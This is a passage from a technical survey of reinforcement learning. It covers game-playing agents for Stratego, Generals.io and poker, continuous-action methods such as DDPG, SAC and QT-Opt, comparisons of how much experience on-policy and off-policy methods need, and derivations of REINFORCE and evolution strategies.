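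All seven methods learn from sampled games, but tabular methods are far more precise when a program can go through the whole game. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of 0.14, while a tabular form of CFR reached 0.0004 after 512 iterations.

### Stratego, Generals.io and poker

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows more than 10³³ configurations. Strong play requires considerable randomness, since an opponent could otherwise learn to guess where the important pieces are. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Google DeepMind's DeepNash, which used regularised self-play without search to reach the level of human experts, though not that of the best players.

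Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* with a program called Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while they estimate that training DeepNash cost at least $3 million.

Ataraxos learns by playing against itself. It starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both in proportion, as the calculation for matching pennies requires. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

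The policy gradient only partly explains the result against Niemeijer, because Ataraxos also searches before each move. It guesses the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves and makes one more regularised update for the current decision. But in Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, the trained network beat three of the four top-ranked players in 50-game series without search. Its narrowest win was against Niemeijer, by 26 games to 21 with 3 draws.

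A simpler method was enough for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move simultaneously and see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent using PPO with an entropy bonus. It played against its current self and received a reward only for winning or losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

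The version that played these games used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. From the 4,000th round onwards, this average was stronger than the latest parameters in every test. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains responses to earlier opponents that the current policy no longer meets. This would help against cycling like that in matching pennies, but they did not test the explanation separately.

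In poker, by contrast, CFR and its successors produced the programs that beat professional players, and *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that newer approaches have not surpassed them. Two-player Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to reason about all of them explicitly, which is impossible in Stratego. CFR also gets a good random policy from values without a softmax temperature. It accumulates values over many rounds and averages the resulting policies instead of acting greedily on the latest estimates.

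Search has also succeeded in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board and much more information is hidden than in poker. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, the first superhuman program for the game, and credit its strength to advances in search.

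## Choosing among continuous or very many actions

Acting greedily and computing Q-learning's targets both require finding the highest action value in a state. This is easy when the actions are the few buttons of an Atari game, and a network can even score all the tens of thousands of entries in a language model's vocabulary at once. It is harder when the actions are a robot's movements.

### The cost of the maximum

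A robot arm with seven joints and eleven possible settings for each has 11⁷, or about 19.5 million, combinations of settings. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that even three settings per joint (backward, off and forward) give 2,187. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls has about 10 billion combinations at three settings each. Treating every combination as a separate action also ignores the similar effects of neighbouring settings.

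If actions are continuous, the agent cannot compare them one by one. It has to search for the action a that maximises Q(s, a), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this puts an optimisation problem inside every Bellman update. A training step on 256 recorded transitions needs 256 such searches. Lillicrap and colleagues considered this too slow for large networks.

### Gaussian policies

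A policy gradient agent does not need the maximum. It draws an action from its policy and differentiates the log-probability of that action. For continuous actions the policy is usually a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and a neural network outputs its mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). Lehmann gives the density as

π(a|s) = exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

The policy gradient theorem still holds, with this density in place of the action probabilities and an integral in place of the sum over actions. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the quantity that statisticians call the score:

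∇ln π(a|s) = [(a − μ)/σ²] ∇μ + [((a − μ)² − σ²)/σ³] ∇σ.

If an action turns out better than expected, the update moves the mean towards it. The update also widens the distribution if the action was more than one standard deviation from the mean, and narrows it otherwise. For seven joints with independent noise, the agent draws seven numbers and adds up seven of these expressions. Since real controls have limits, implementations clip the sampled actions or squash them into the allowed range.

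The drawback of estimating the policy gradient from sampled actions is noise. Consider a single decision with Q(a) = −(a − 3)² and a Gaussian policy with mean μ = 2 and standard deviation σ. The expected return is −(μ − 3)² − σ², so its slope in μ is 2 for every σ. If the observed reward contains random noise with a variance of 1 and the agent subtracts the exact expected return as a baseline, the slope estimates from single actions average 2. Their variance is 8 + 10σ² + 1/σ², which is 19 for σ = 1 and about 108 for σ = 0.1. The variance is high for a narrow policy because it tries nearly identical actions, whose expected rewards differ by much less than the noise.

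*Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) cites the general result that the variance of the gradient estimate grows as 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy's actions. The gradient therefore becomes harder to estimate as the agent settles on a good action and σ shrinks. Having many controls makes this worse, because the estimate for each control uses the same return, which also reflects the random movements of the others.

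### Following the slope of Q

Silver and colleagues removed the randomness from the policy. Unlike a greedy choice from a list, a continuous action can change by a small amount, so a deterministic policy a = μ(s) can have a useful derivative. Their deterministic policy gradient theorem is

∇J = Σ d(s) ∇μ(s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂a, with the last derivative taken at a = μ(s).

The sum becomes an integral if the states are continuous. In each state, ∂Q/∂a shows which way to move the action to increase its value, and ∇μ(s) shows how to change the parameters to move it that way.

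The proof follows the same steps as that of the original theorem. The value of a state is now V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)), so the parameters affect it through the present action and through the values of later states:

∇V(s) = ∇μ(s) ∂Q/∂a + γE[∇V(s′)].

Unrolling this equation gives the theorem, which again contains no derivative of the state visitation. The theorem requires rewards and transition probabilities that change smoothly with the action. Researchers had believed that this gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment. Silver and colleagues also proved that for a wide class of random policies, the ordinary policy gradient approaches the deterministic one as σ goes to zero.

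In the example, ∂Q/∂a at a = 2 is exactly 2, and no sampling is needed. An agent that keeps a Gaussian policy can also use the slope of Q, by averaging it over sampled actions. The table compares the variance of the two kinds of estimate, both of which average 2:

| σ | From the observed reward | From the slope of the exact Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 108 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 10,008 | 0.0004 |

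The last column assumes that the agent knows Q. The agent cannot tell from a single return how a slightly different action would have turned out, so it has to learn a critic and differentiate it, whereas REINFORCE does not need a critic.

Silver and colleagues compared deterministic and stochastic policy gradients on a single decision with 10, 25 or 50 continuous controls and a quadratic cost. The deterministic method did better, and its advantage grew with the number of controls. With 50, its cost was several orders of magnitude lower. On three standard tasks with few controls, it was only slightly better. It also learned to hit a target with a simulated octopus arm that has 20 controls, reaching a good solution in all ten training runs.

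The theorem also makes it easier to learn from another policy's data. Because the formula contains no average over the policy's own actions, the agent can explore with a noisy version of its policy and still learn about the noise-free one. If the states also come from the other policy, the formula is an approximation, because it omits a term for how Q changes with the policy's parameters.

### DDPG and soft actor-critic

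Lillicrap and colleagues combined this gradient with the replay buffer and target networks of DQN in an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The critic's target is

r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)),

in which the actor's action takes the place of the maximum. The actor then moves its actions up the slope of the critic. Slowly updated copies of both networks supply the targets, and without them learning was very poor in many tasks. With a single set of hyperparameters, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks, including walking and driving. On many of them it rivalled a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics.

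DDPG was hard to stabilise. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3), a successor from 2018, trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates, and updates the actor less often.

In the same year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, added an entropy bonus and made the actor random. With such a bonus, the best policy in each state is proportional to exp(Q/τ). For continuous actions, normalising this expression requires an integral over all actions, which is impractical. Soft actor-critic (SAC) instead fits a Gaussian by minimising its KL divergence from that ideal policy. The unknown normalising constant does not depend on the actor, so it drops out, and the actor only has to minimise the average of

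τ ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a).

The actor computes its action as a = μ(s) + σ(s)ε, where ε is random noise from a fixed distribution. The action is then a differentiable function of the actor's parameters, so the gradient can pass through Q as in DDPG. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

In the tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, SAC matched earlier methods on easy tasks and clearly outperformed them on harder ones. SAC learned to control a four-legged robot and two humanoids, while DDPG made no progress on any of them. The results of a deterministic variant of SAC varied widely between runs, which suggests that SAC's randomness helps to stabilise learning. SAC was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because larger rewards have the same effect as a lower temperature. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* still lists SAC among the most widely used algorithms for continuous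 control.

### Policy optimisation or an approximate maximum?

Haarnoja and colleagues remark that DDPG is both a deterministic actor-critic method and an approximate form of Q-learning. Which description fits better depends on how fast each network learns. If the actor found the action with the highest Q-value before every critic update, the target r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)) would equal r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and DDPG would be Q-learning with a trained network to find the maximising action. If the critic instead evaluated the current policy accurately before every small actor step, and the states came from that policy, DDPG would follow the policy gradient. In practice the two networks learn together and neither condition holds.

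Either way, the critic's errors affect the actor, and a critic can estimate values accurately but get their slopes badly wrong. Suppose the critic's estimate in the earlier example differs from the true Q by 0.01 sin(1000a). The error is never more than 0.01, but its slope can be as large as 10. At a = 2, the critic's slope is about −1.7 instead of 2, so the actor moves away from the best action. Neural networks are usually smoother than this, but training them to fit values does not directly control their slopes.

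Silver and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient from an approximate critic may not point in a direction that improves the policy. They showed that a critic linear in a − μ(s) preserves the true gradient if it fits the slopes of Q with respect to the action as well as possible, but an agent cannot easily observe those slopes. A critic that overestimates every action by the same amount does no harm, because its slopes are still correct. This may partly explain why DDPG learned good policies on hard tasks where Lillicrap and colleagues found its value estimates to be poor.

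The actor also finds only a local maximum. If Q has two peaks with a valley between them, following the slope leads to the nearer peak, even if the other is higher.

### Making the maximum easier to find

The value side has answers that avoid the actor's hill climbing. One is to restrict Q to a shape whose peak is known. Normalised advantage functions (NAF), introduced in 2016, make Q quadratic in the action. For one control this means

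Q(s, a) = V(s) − c(s)(a − μ(s))²,

where a network outputs V, μ and a positive c. The best action is μ(s) and its value is V(s), so no search is necessary. But the shape allows only one peak. Suppose that steering left or right round an obstacle is worth 1 and going straight is worth 0. The best fit of this kind to the three values is a flat line at 2/3, which does not even show that going straight is worse.

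Robotic grasping has the same problem, since reaching for either of two objects is worth more than reaching into the gap between them. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) therefore does not restrict the shape of Q and searches for its maximum by sampling. It uses the cross-entropy method, which had worked well for finding policy weights in Tetris, to find actions. The agent evaluates 64 random actions, fits a Gaussian to the best six, and draws 64 more from it. It repeats this search for every movement and every training target, with a thousand parallel processes computing the targets.

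Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. The reward was 1 for lifting an object, with a small penalty for each step. An agent trained only on these records succeeded in 87% of attempts on objects it had never seen. After 28,000 more grasps with its latest policy, it reached 96%, compared with 78% for an earlier system that did not plan beyond the next grasp. It also learned to separate objects before picking them up and to try again when one slipped.

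Sampling becomes inefficient with many controls. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, instead learned separate values for each control and averaged them:

Q(s, a) = (1/M) Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ), summed over the M controls.

A decoupled Q-network (DecQN) estimates an action's value as the average of one term per control. The average is highest when each term is at its highest, so the agent can choose the best setting for each control separately. Seven joints with eleven settings each then need 77 values instead of 19.5 million. With only three settings per control (full force in either direction, or none), DecQN performed about as well as leading actor-critic methods, including on a simulated dog with 38 controls, for which ordinary DQN would need about 10¹⁸ outputs. It was also competitive when learning from images, except on the humanoid, where it did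 somewhat worse.

Separate values for each part of an action cannot represent every interaction between the parts. Suppose two motors earn 1 for pushing in the same direction and −1 for pushing in opposite directions. If each pushes either way with equal probability, both directions are worth 0 on average to each motor, so the separate values don't favour a direction in which to coordinate. But if the second motor pushes forward with probability 0.9 in a particular state, then in that state pushing forward is worth 0.8 to the first motor and pushing backward is worth −0.8. In a similar game, Seyde and colleagues found that DecQN could not reliably solve a one-step version with high penalties, but it solved a longer version in which both controls could respond to the current velocity.

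If full force or none is enough to do well on these benchmarks, they do not test whether an agent can choose a precise continuous action. Research on finer grids continues, and *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) studies grids that adapt during training. Policy-based methods can also split up the action, as a Gaussian policy does when it uses independent noise for each joint. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) applies such splits to DQN, SAC and PPO.

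### Recent methods without an actor

Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, revived an idea that Baird and Klopf had proposed in 1993. In their method, Q3C, one network proposes a set of candidate actions for the current state and another estimates their values. The value of any other action is a weighted average of the candidates' values, in which candidate i has the weight

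wᵢ = 1/(|a − aᵢ|² + c(Q_max − Qᵢ)).

Q is an average of the candidates' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Its highest point is therefore at the best candidate, and the agent only has to compare the candidates to find it. Unlike a quadratic, Q can have several peaks. An extra loss term keeps the candidates apart. Without this term, the candidates gathered at the edges of the action range, and the average return for a simulated two-legged runner fell from 9,469 to 5,283.

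Korkmaz and colleagues also tested versions of the tasks in which only actions inside certain regions had any effect. This breaks Q into many separate peaks. The average returns over ten runs were:

| Task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,113 | 501 | 3,206 |
| Two-legged runner | 9,985 | 3,532 | 9,469 |
| Four-legged walker | 5,168 | −18 | 3,698 |
| Hopper, restricted actions | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |
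| Runner, restricted actions | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |
| Pendulum, restricted actions | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |

Q3C did better than TD3 on all three restricted tasks, although returns on the hopper and the runner varied widely between runs. On the ordinary tasks, its way of finding the maximum did not clearly help, and it did worse on the four-legged walker. The quadratic method unexpectedly did best on the restricted runner.

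Ki, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Critic without Actor*, removed the actor and generated each action directly from the gradient of a critic that also takes a noise level as input. Changes in the critic therefore affect the agent's actions immediately, without first having to update a separate actor, and the agent can still produce several distinct good actions. On standard benchmarks, it was competitive with ordinary actor-critic methods and with diffusion-based actors, which require more computation.

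### Better searches and larger errors

Difficulty finding the highest-valued action limits performance in the restricted tasks, where TD3's actor gets stuck on a local peak and comparing candidate actions helps. On ordinary benchmarks, methods that use a trained actor, separate values for each control or a list of candidates often reach similar returns, so this difficulty probably doesn't limit them.

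A better search does not correct errors in Q, and it can increase the overestimation that Double DQN was meant to reduce. Suppose all actions are worth the same and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of 128 estimates is then about 2.6 too high on average, and the highest of 19.5 million is about 5.4 too high. In a neural network, similar actions have similar errors, so the overestimation grows more slowly with the number of actions, but a thorough search still tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates.

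This problem is worse with recorded data, as in the work of Dong and colleagues. For this setting, *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, recommends maximising Q with a numerical solver instead of a trained actor, partly because the designer can then include other objectives and penalties when choosing actions. Without a penalty for actions unlike those in the data, a solver can choose actions whose values are overestimated, just as an actor can.

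The grasping robots give the best evidence of how much the accuracy of Q matters. Their success rate rose from 87% to 96% after data from the agent's own recent attempts was added, with the search procedure unchanged. Kalashnikov and colleagues think that these attempts probably corrected values that were too optimistic. DecQN, Q3C and the grasping agent have no actor, but each still needs a second set of value estimates to counter overestimation, as TD3 and SAC do. An agent that trains a Gaussian policy on observed returns doesn't need to maximise Q or estimate it accurately, but it has to keep collecting new data with its current policy.

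## How much experience each approach needs

Policy gradient methods usually need more experience than methods that learn action values. Their gradient estimates are noisy, and the agent has to discard its old data and collect more whenever the policy changes. But they don't always take longer to train, because a fast simulator can produce millions of steps in a few minutes.

### Noise and the length of the episode

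REINFORCE adjusts the probability of an action according to the whole return that follows, even if the action has no effect on most of that return. Suppose an episode consists of T choices between two equally likely actions, one of which earns 1 and the other −1. No choice affects the later ones, and each has its own pair of softmax scores. The slope of J with respect to the gap between the first choice's two scores is 0.5. Single-episode estimates of this slope average 0.5, but their variance is (T − 1)/4, all of it from the later choices.

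Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N. To reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the slope, the agent needs about 9,900 episodes if T = 100 and 99,900 if T = 1,000. The longer episodes also have ten times as many steps, so the total number of steps needed grows with the square of the horizon.

A value baseline does not help here because the expected return is already zero at every step. With exact advantages, every episode would give an estimate of 0.5.

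*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) calculated the effect of this noise in a standard control problem. The state is a list of n numbers and the action is a list of d numbers. The next state is a linear function of both, plus a random disturbance. At each of T steps, the agent receives a penalty equal to the squared distance of the state from zero. Tu and Recht chose systems in which the right action cancels the predictable part of the next state, which ensures that the policy gradient reaches the best policy.

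They compared REINFORCE with a method that estimates the linear equations from random actions and then calculates the best policy for them. For a simple family of systems and a large number of episodes N, the learned policy's expected extra cost is of the following order:

| Method | Extra cost | Relative to the fitted model, for n = 10, d = 5, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |
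| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantages | d²n/N | 5 |
| Fitted model | dn/N | 1 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the formulas leave out constants. The first three formulas are lower bounds and assume that the agent has the exact values or advantages, which it would normally have to estimate.

This result comes from a comparison with a fitted model, so it does not show that Q-learning would do better. Temporal-difference learning also did worse than the model in a related test, estimating the value of a fixed policy. In one family of systems, its squared error was about n times as large.

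### Reusing data from older policies

In the policy gradient theorem, the gradient is an average over the states and actions of the current policy π. An agent can still use an episode from an older policy μ if it multiplies the episode's gradient estimate by an importance weight. This weight is the episode's probability under π divided by its probability under μ. The transition probabilities cancel, so the weight is the product of π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over all the steps.

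Suppose the old policy chose two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.6. Each step then multiplies the episode's weight by 1.2 for the first action or 0.8 for the second. Over 100 steps, an episode that takes the first action 60 times has a weight of 7.5, one that takes it 50 times has a weight of 0.13, and one that takes it 40 times has a weight of 0.002. The weights average 1, so the gradient estimate is correct on average, but a few episodes dominate it.

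A common rule of thumb for estimating how many new episodes the old data is worth is to divide the number of old episodes by the average squared weight, which here is 1.04ᵀ for episodes of T steps. By this measure, 1,000 old episodes are worth about 676 new ones if episodes last 10 steps, 20 if they last 100, and less than one if they last 200.

Importance weighting becomes harder as the number of controls grows. For a robot with 29 joints and a Gaussian policy, shifting every joint's mean action by a fifth of a standard deviation gives an average squared weight of 3.2 after one step and about 110,000 after ten. For this reason, Kim, Lee and colleagues consider importance weighting impractical for modern robots (*FlashSAC*, 2026).

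PPO reuses data only briefly. It weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data, without multiplying the ratios for successive actions together. It also limits how far the current policy moves from the one that collected the data. In *Bridging the Gap*, a paper on walking robots, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) had PPO make five passes over each batch before discarding it. One-step Q-learning can learn from any policy's data without importance weights.

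### Bias over long horizons

Bootstrapping allows this reuse, but it also introduces bias. Xu and colleagues showed that the error in a state's value is the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the episode. This matters most when the errors have the same sign. An overestimate of 0.01 per step, for example, adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. If the agent bootstraps only once every 64 steps, about 16 of these errors add up to 0.16.

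A full return has no such bias, but it is noisy. If the rewards are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the return over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 32. Averaging 10,000 returns reduces that to about 0.3, but more data may not reduce the bias at all.

Seohong Park argued in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that accumulated bias is the main obstacle to using Q-learning on tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park noted that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as AlphaGo and the training of language models to reason, do not rely on one-step temporal-difference learning. However, new episodes are easy to generate in these cases, which would favour on-policy methods even if Q-learning had no bias.

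The experiments behind the essay are stronger evidence. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained DQN on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states. As the lock grew, an agent using one-step targets got worse faster than one using 64-step targets. Both agents fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with the distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped little or not at all.

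Park and colleagues then tested methods on simulated robots that had to rearrange eight cubes, solve button puzzles or cross a large maze. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of four tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. Enlarging the network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, was not enough. Computing targets over several steps improved the results on many of the tasks. The only method that made progress on all four also split the policy in two, with one part choosing intermediate goals and the other choosing actions to reach them.

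Bias cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four standard methods imitated the recorded actions without learning values, and it failed with the cubes too. Splitting its policy in the same way improved it. The experiments did not include a policy gradient method that collected its own data, so they show a weakness of value learning but not whether such a method would have succeeded.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify from recorded data.

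### Trading computation for data

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, were more optimistic about learning action values. They varied σ, the number of network updates per step of experience, and found that the experience needed to reach a given return was approximately

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α,

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to the results. More updates get more out of each step, but no number of updates reduces the requirement below D_min.

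Suppose D_min is 1 million steps, the second term is also 1 million at σ = 1, and α = 0.5:

| Updates per step, σ | Steps needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 6 million |
| 16 | 1.25 million | 20 million |

The last row has 0.75 million fewer steps than the first but 18 million more updates. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time or money each step takes.

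Rybkin and colleagues fitted their formulas to small runs of SAC and two other algorithms on 12 control tasks. The formulas then predicted how much data and computation larger runs needed. To get good results, they had to reduce the batch size and the learning rate as σ increased. They did not study how large the network should be, and only one of the tasks used a massively parallel simulator.

These findings are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, who asked whether more recorded data would solve much longer tasks. Rybkin and colleagues predicted the resources needed to reach a given return on ordinary control tasks, where the agent could keep collecting data. A method can scale predictably on those tasks and still fail to solve much longer ones when given more recorded data.

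### Atari games with equal experience

Value-based agents learn more from the same number of Atari frames. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports average scores over ten runs of 10 million frames each. In the first nine games in alphabetical order, PPO scored lower than both DQN and Rainbow. The table shows five of them, along with PPO's scores after 40 million frames from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced it:

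| Game | DQN, 10 million | Rainbow, 10 million | PPO, 10 million | PPO, 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 925 | 1,220 | 320 | 1,850 |
| Assault | 988 | 1,430 | 423 | 4,972 |
| Asterix | 2,381 | 2,699 | 296 | 4,533 |
| Bank Heist | 474 | 895 | 187 | 1,281 |
| Battle Zone | 3,598 | 20,209 | 2,200 | 17,367 |

With four times the data, PPO beat Rainbow's earlier scores in four of these five games. The last column comes from a different setup, so it is only roughly comparable.

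The additional frames may take little time. *Deep SPI* (2025) reports about 17 minutes per PPO run on Atari, and cites about 40 hours for SAC to process the same number of frames. This comparison overstates the difference between the algorithms, because the SAC figure comes from other work that used different hardware and did not run many games in parallel.

Learning action values can be fast, as PQN shows. In tests by Gallici and colleagues, PQN needed fewer frames and less time than PPO. It made 780,000 network updates, compared with 12.5 million for Double DQN.

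### Robots in simulation

In simulated robotics, a method that uses more experience can still finish training sooner. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trained controllers for an underwater vehicle. PPO finished 20 million steps in 7.3 minutes. The off-policy methods, SAC and TD3, used only 1.8 to 9 million steps but took 34.4 and 81.8 minutes. PPO processed each step 25 to 50 times faster.

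Comparisons of how much experience each approach needs depend on how each method uses the simulator. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO often reached high returns sooner than SAC, but PPO ran 2,048 copies of the environment while SAC kept its usual settings.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) gave an off-policy method the same advantage. They ran TD3 with hundreds or thousands of simulated robots, updated the networks only two to eight times per round of parallel steps, and used large batches of 32,768 recorded steps. Their critic also learned a distribution of returns instead of a single average. FastTD3 solved a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one GPU, while earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks from the same benchmark after 48 hours. It also learned to walk in less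 time than PPO, particularly on rough ground.

However, a high return did not guarantee a usable walk. With rewards that other researchers had tuned for PPO, FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unsuitable for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this, but PPO trained with the same penalties produced a walk that was too slow. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) extended the approach to controlling all of a humanoid's joints.

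Kim and colleagues combined parallel simulation with larger networks. Their version of SAC, FlashSAC, makes two updates for every 1,024 new steps and keeps up to 10 million old ones. To prevent critic errors from growing, it limits the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients. They tested it on 25 tasks in fast simulators, with 50 million steps for FlashSAC and 200 million for PPO. FlashSAC was only slightly better on tasks with few controls, but clearly better with robot hands and humanoids, and it used about a third of the computation. The time needed to train a real humanoid's walking policy in simulation also fell sharply:

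| Task for the real robot | FlashSAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

Sabatini and colleagues found a smaller benefit on seven walking robots, using rewards designed for PPO. They modified SAC by matching the range of possible actions to the robot's joint limits, starting the robot with small movements around its normal posture, calculating targets over five steps, and no longer treating time limits as failures when training the critic. With these changes, SAC matched PPO's returns on the four-legged robots and exceeded them on the humanoids, but it still took longer to train and varied more between runs. It made 200 network updates per round of data collection, compared with PPO's 20, and used larger networks.

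Both studies found that off-policy learning can match or exceed PPO's returns, with the largest gains on humanoids. Their findings on training time conflict, perhaps because their networks and update schedules differ. *QTOP* (November 2026) still describes PPO as the most common choice for parallel simulation and says off-policy methods are hard to scale without modification.

### When new data is cheap

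Discarding data makes sense if collecting more takes less time than learning more from the old data. Suppose a policy gradient method needs 20 million steps and 7 minutes of computation, while an off-policy method needs 2 million steps and 34 minutes. The policy gradient method is faster overall if the extra 18 million steps take less than 27 minutes to collect, or 0.09 milliseconds each. Thousands of simulated robots on a GPU can collect steps this quickly. A real robot that takes 50 steps per second would need 4.6 days to collect 20 million steps and 11 hours for 2 million.

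*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly advises choosing according to whether new experience or training time is the main constraint. Many simulations, such as those that render camera images or model complicated contacts, are too slow for the approach that needs more experience. When Kim and colleagues ran one copy of the environment at a time, PPO did particularly badly.

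Steps that are quick to simulate are also of little use if they rarely contain a reward. *FlashRFCL* (2026) trained agents on tasks with sparse rewards and one demonstration of each task. FlashSAC and FastTD3 learned the tasks, but PPO failed completely, even in a fast simulator. Because PPO is on-policy, it used the demonstration only to choose starting states and could not learn from the recorded actions.

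## How much direct policy optimisation depends on the theorem

Direct policy optimisation is possible without the policy gradient theorem. Williams published REINFORCE seven years before Sutton and colleagues proved the theorem, and other methods improve a policy without differentiating it. Even the standard policy gradient algorithms do not follow the theorem's formula exactly. The theorem's main contribution is to show how learned action values can guide direct policy optimisation.

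### The gradient from whole episodes

Williams's method follows from the probability of a complete episode. Let τ be an episode, P(τ) its probability and R(τ) its return, so that J = Σ P(τ)R(τ), summed over all possible episodes. Only P(τ) depends on θ, and ∇P = P∇ln P, so

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇ln P(τ).

P(τ) is a product of probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(τ) = ln P(s₀) + Σ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ ln P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

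The first and last terms belong to the environment and do not change with θ, so their derivatives are zero. This leaves

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ)].

The derivation does not mention how often the agent visits each state.

Jan Peters and J. Andrew Bagnell's overview *Policy Gradient Methods* describes two more steps that lead to the theorem. First, the rewards that came before an action drop out, because ∇ln π averages to zero whatever happened earlier. Second, Q(s, a) can replace the remaining return, because it is that return's average.

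Using Q matters most in long episodes, where whole returns are noisy. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the variance of the whole-episode gradient estimate. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. If rewards accumulate over the episode, it grows as H³, with one factor of H from the sum of the log-derivatives and two from squaring the return. The theorem lets a critic's estimates replace these noisy returns. It also covers agents that run forever and so never complete an episode.

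The whole-episode derivation also needs a random policy. Under a deterministic policy a = μ(s), the parameters affect P(τ) through the transition probabilities. Peters and Bagnell's formula for this case contains the derivative of ln P(s′|s, a) with respect to the action, so the agent needs a model of the environment. Silver and colleagues' deterministic version of the theorem avoids the need for a model by using the slope of Q.

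### Searching over parameters

Some methods treat the policy as a black box, as the cross-entropy search did in Tetris. Evolution strategies (ES) draw N random vectors εᵢ with independent, normally distributed entries, run the policy with parameters θ + σεᵢ, and record each return Rᵢ. The update is

θ ← θ + (α/(Nσ)) Σ Rᵢεᵢ.

On average, this follows the gradient of a smoothed return, the expected return when random noise of size σ is added to the parameters. The proof differentiates a log-probability, as Williams's does, but the random choice is of parameters instead of actions. ES is in effect REINFORCE with a single decision per episode. It needs neither action values nor the policy's derivative.

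ES can therefore improve a greedy policy. In the earlier example with a single weight w, a greedy agent received 4 for any positive w and 1 for any negative w, so the slope was zero at w = −1. With σ = 1, about 16% of the perturbed weights are positive. The smoothed return is 1.48 and its slope is 0.73, so ES raises w. With σ = 0.1, the perturbed weights are almost never positive, and the slope is practically zero again.

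A simple random search tries each perturbation in both directions:

θ ← θ + (α/(2Nσ)) Σ [R(θ + σεᵢ) − R(θ − σεᵢ)]εᵢ.

The subtraction removes whatever the two returns have in common, much as a baseline does. In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht showed that a refined version of the method was competitive on simulated control tasks. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that fairly simple random searches can match PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) on many benchmarks.

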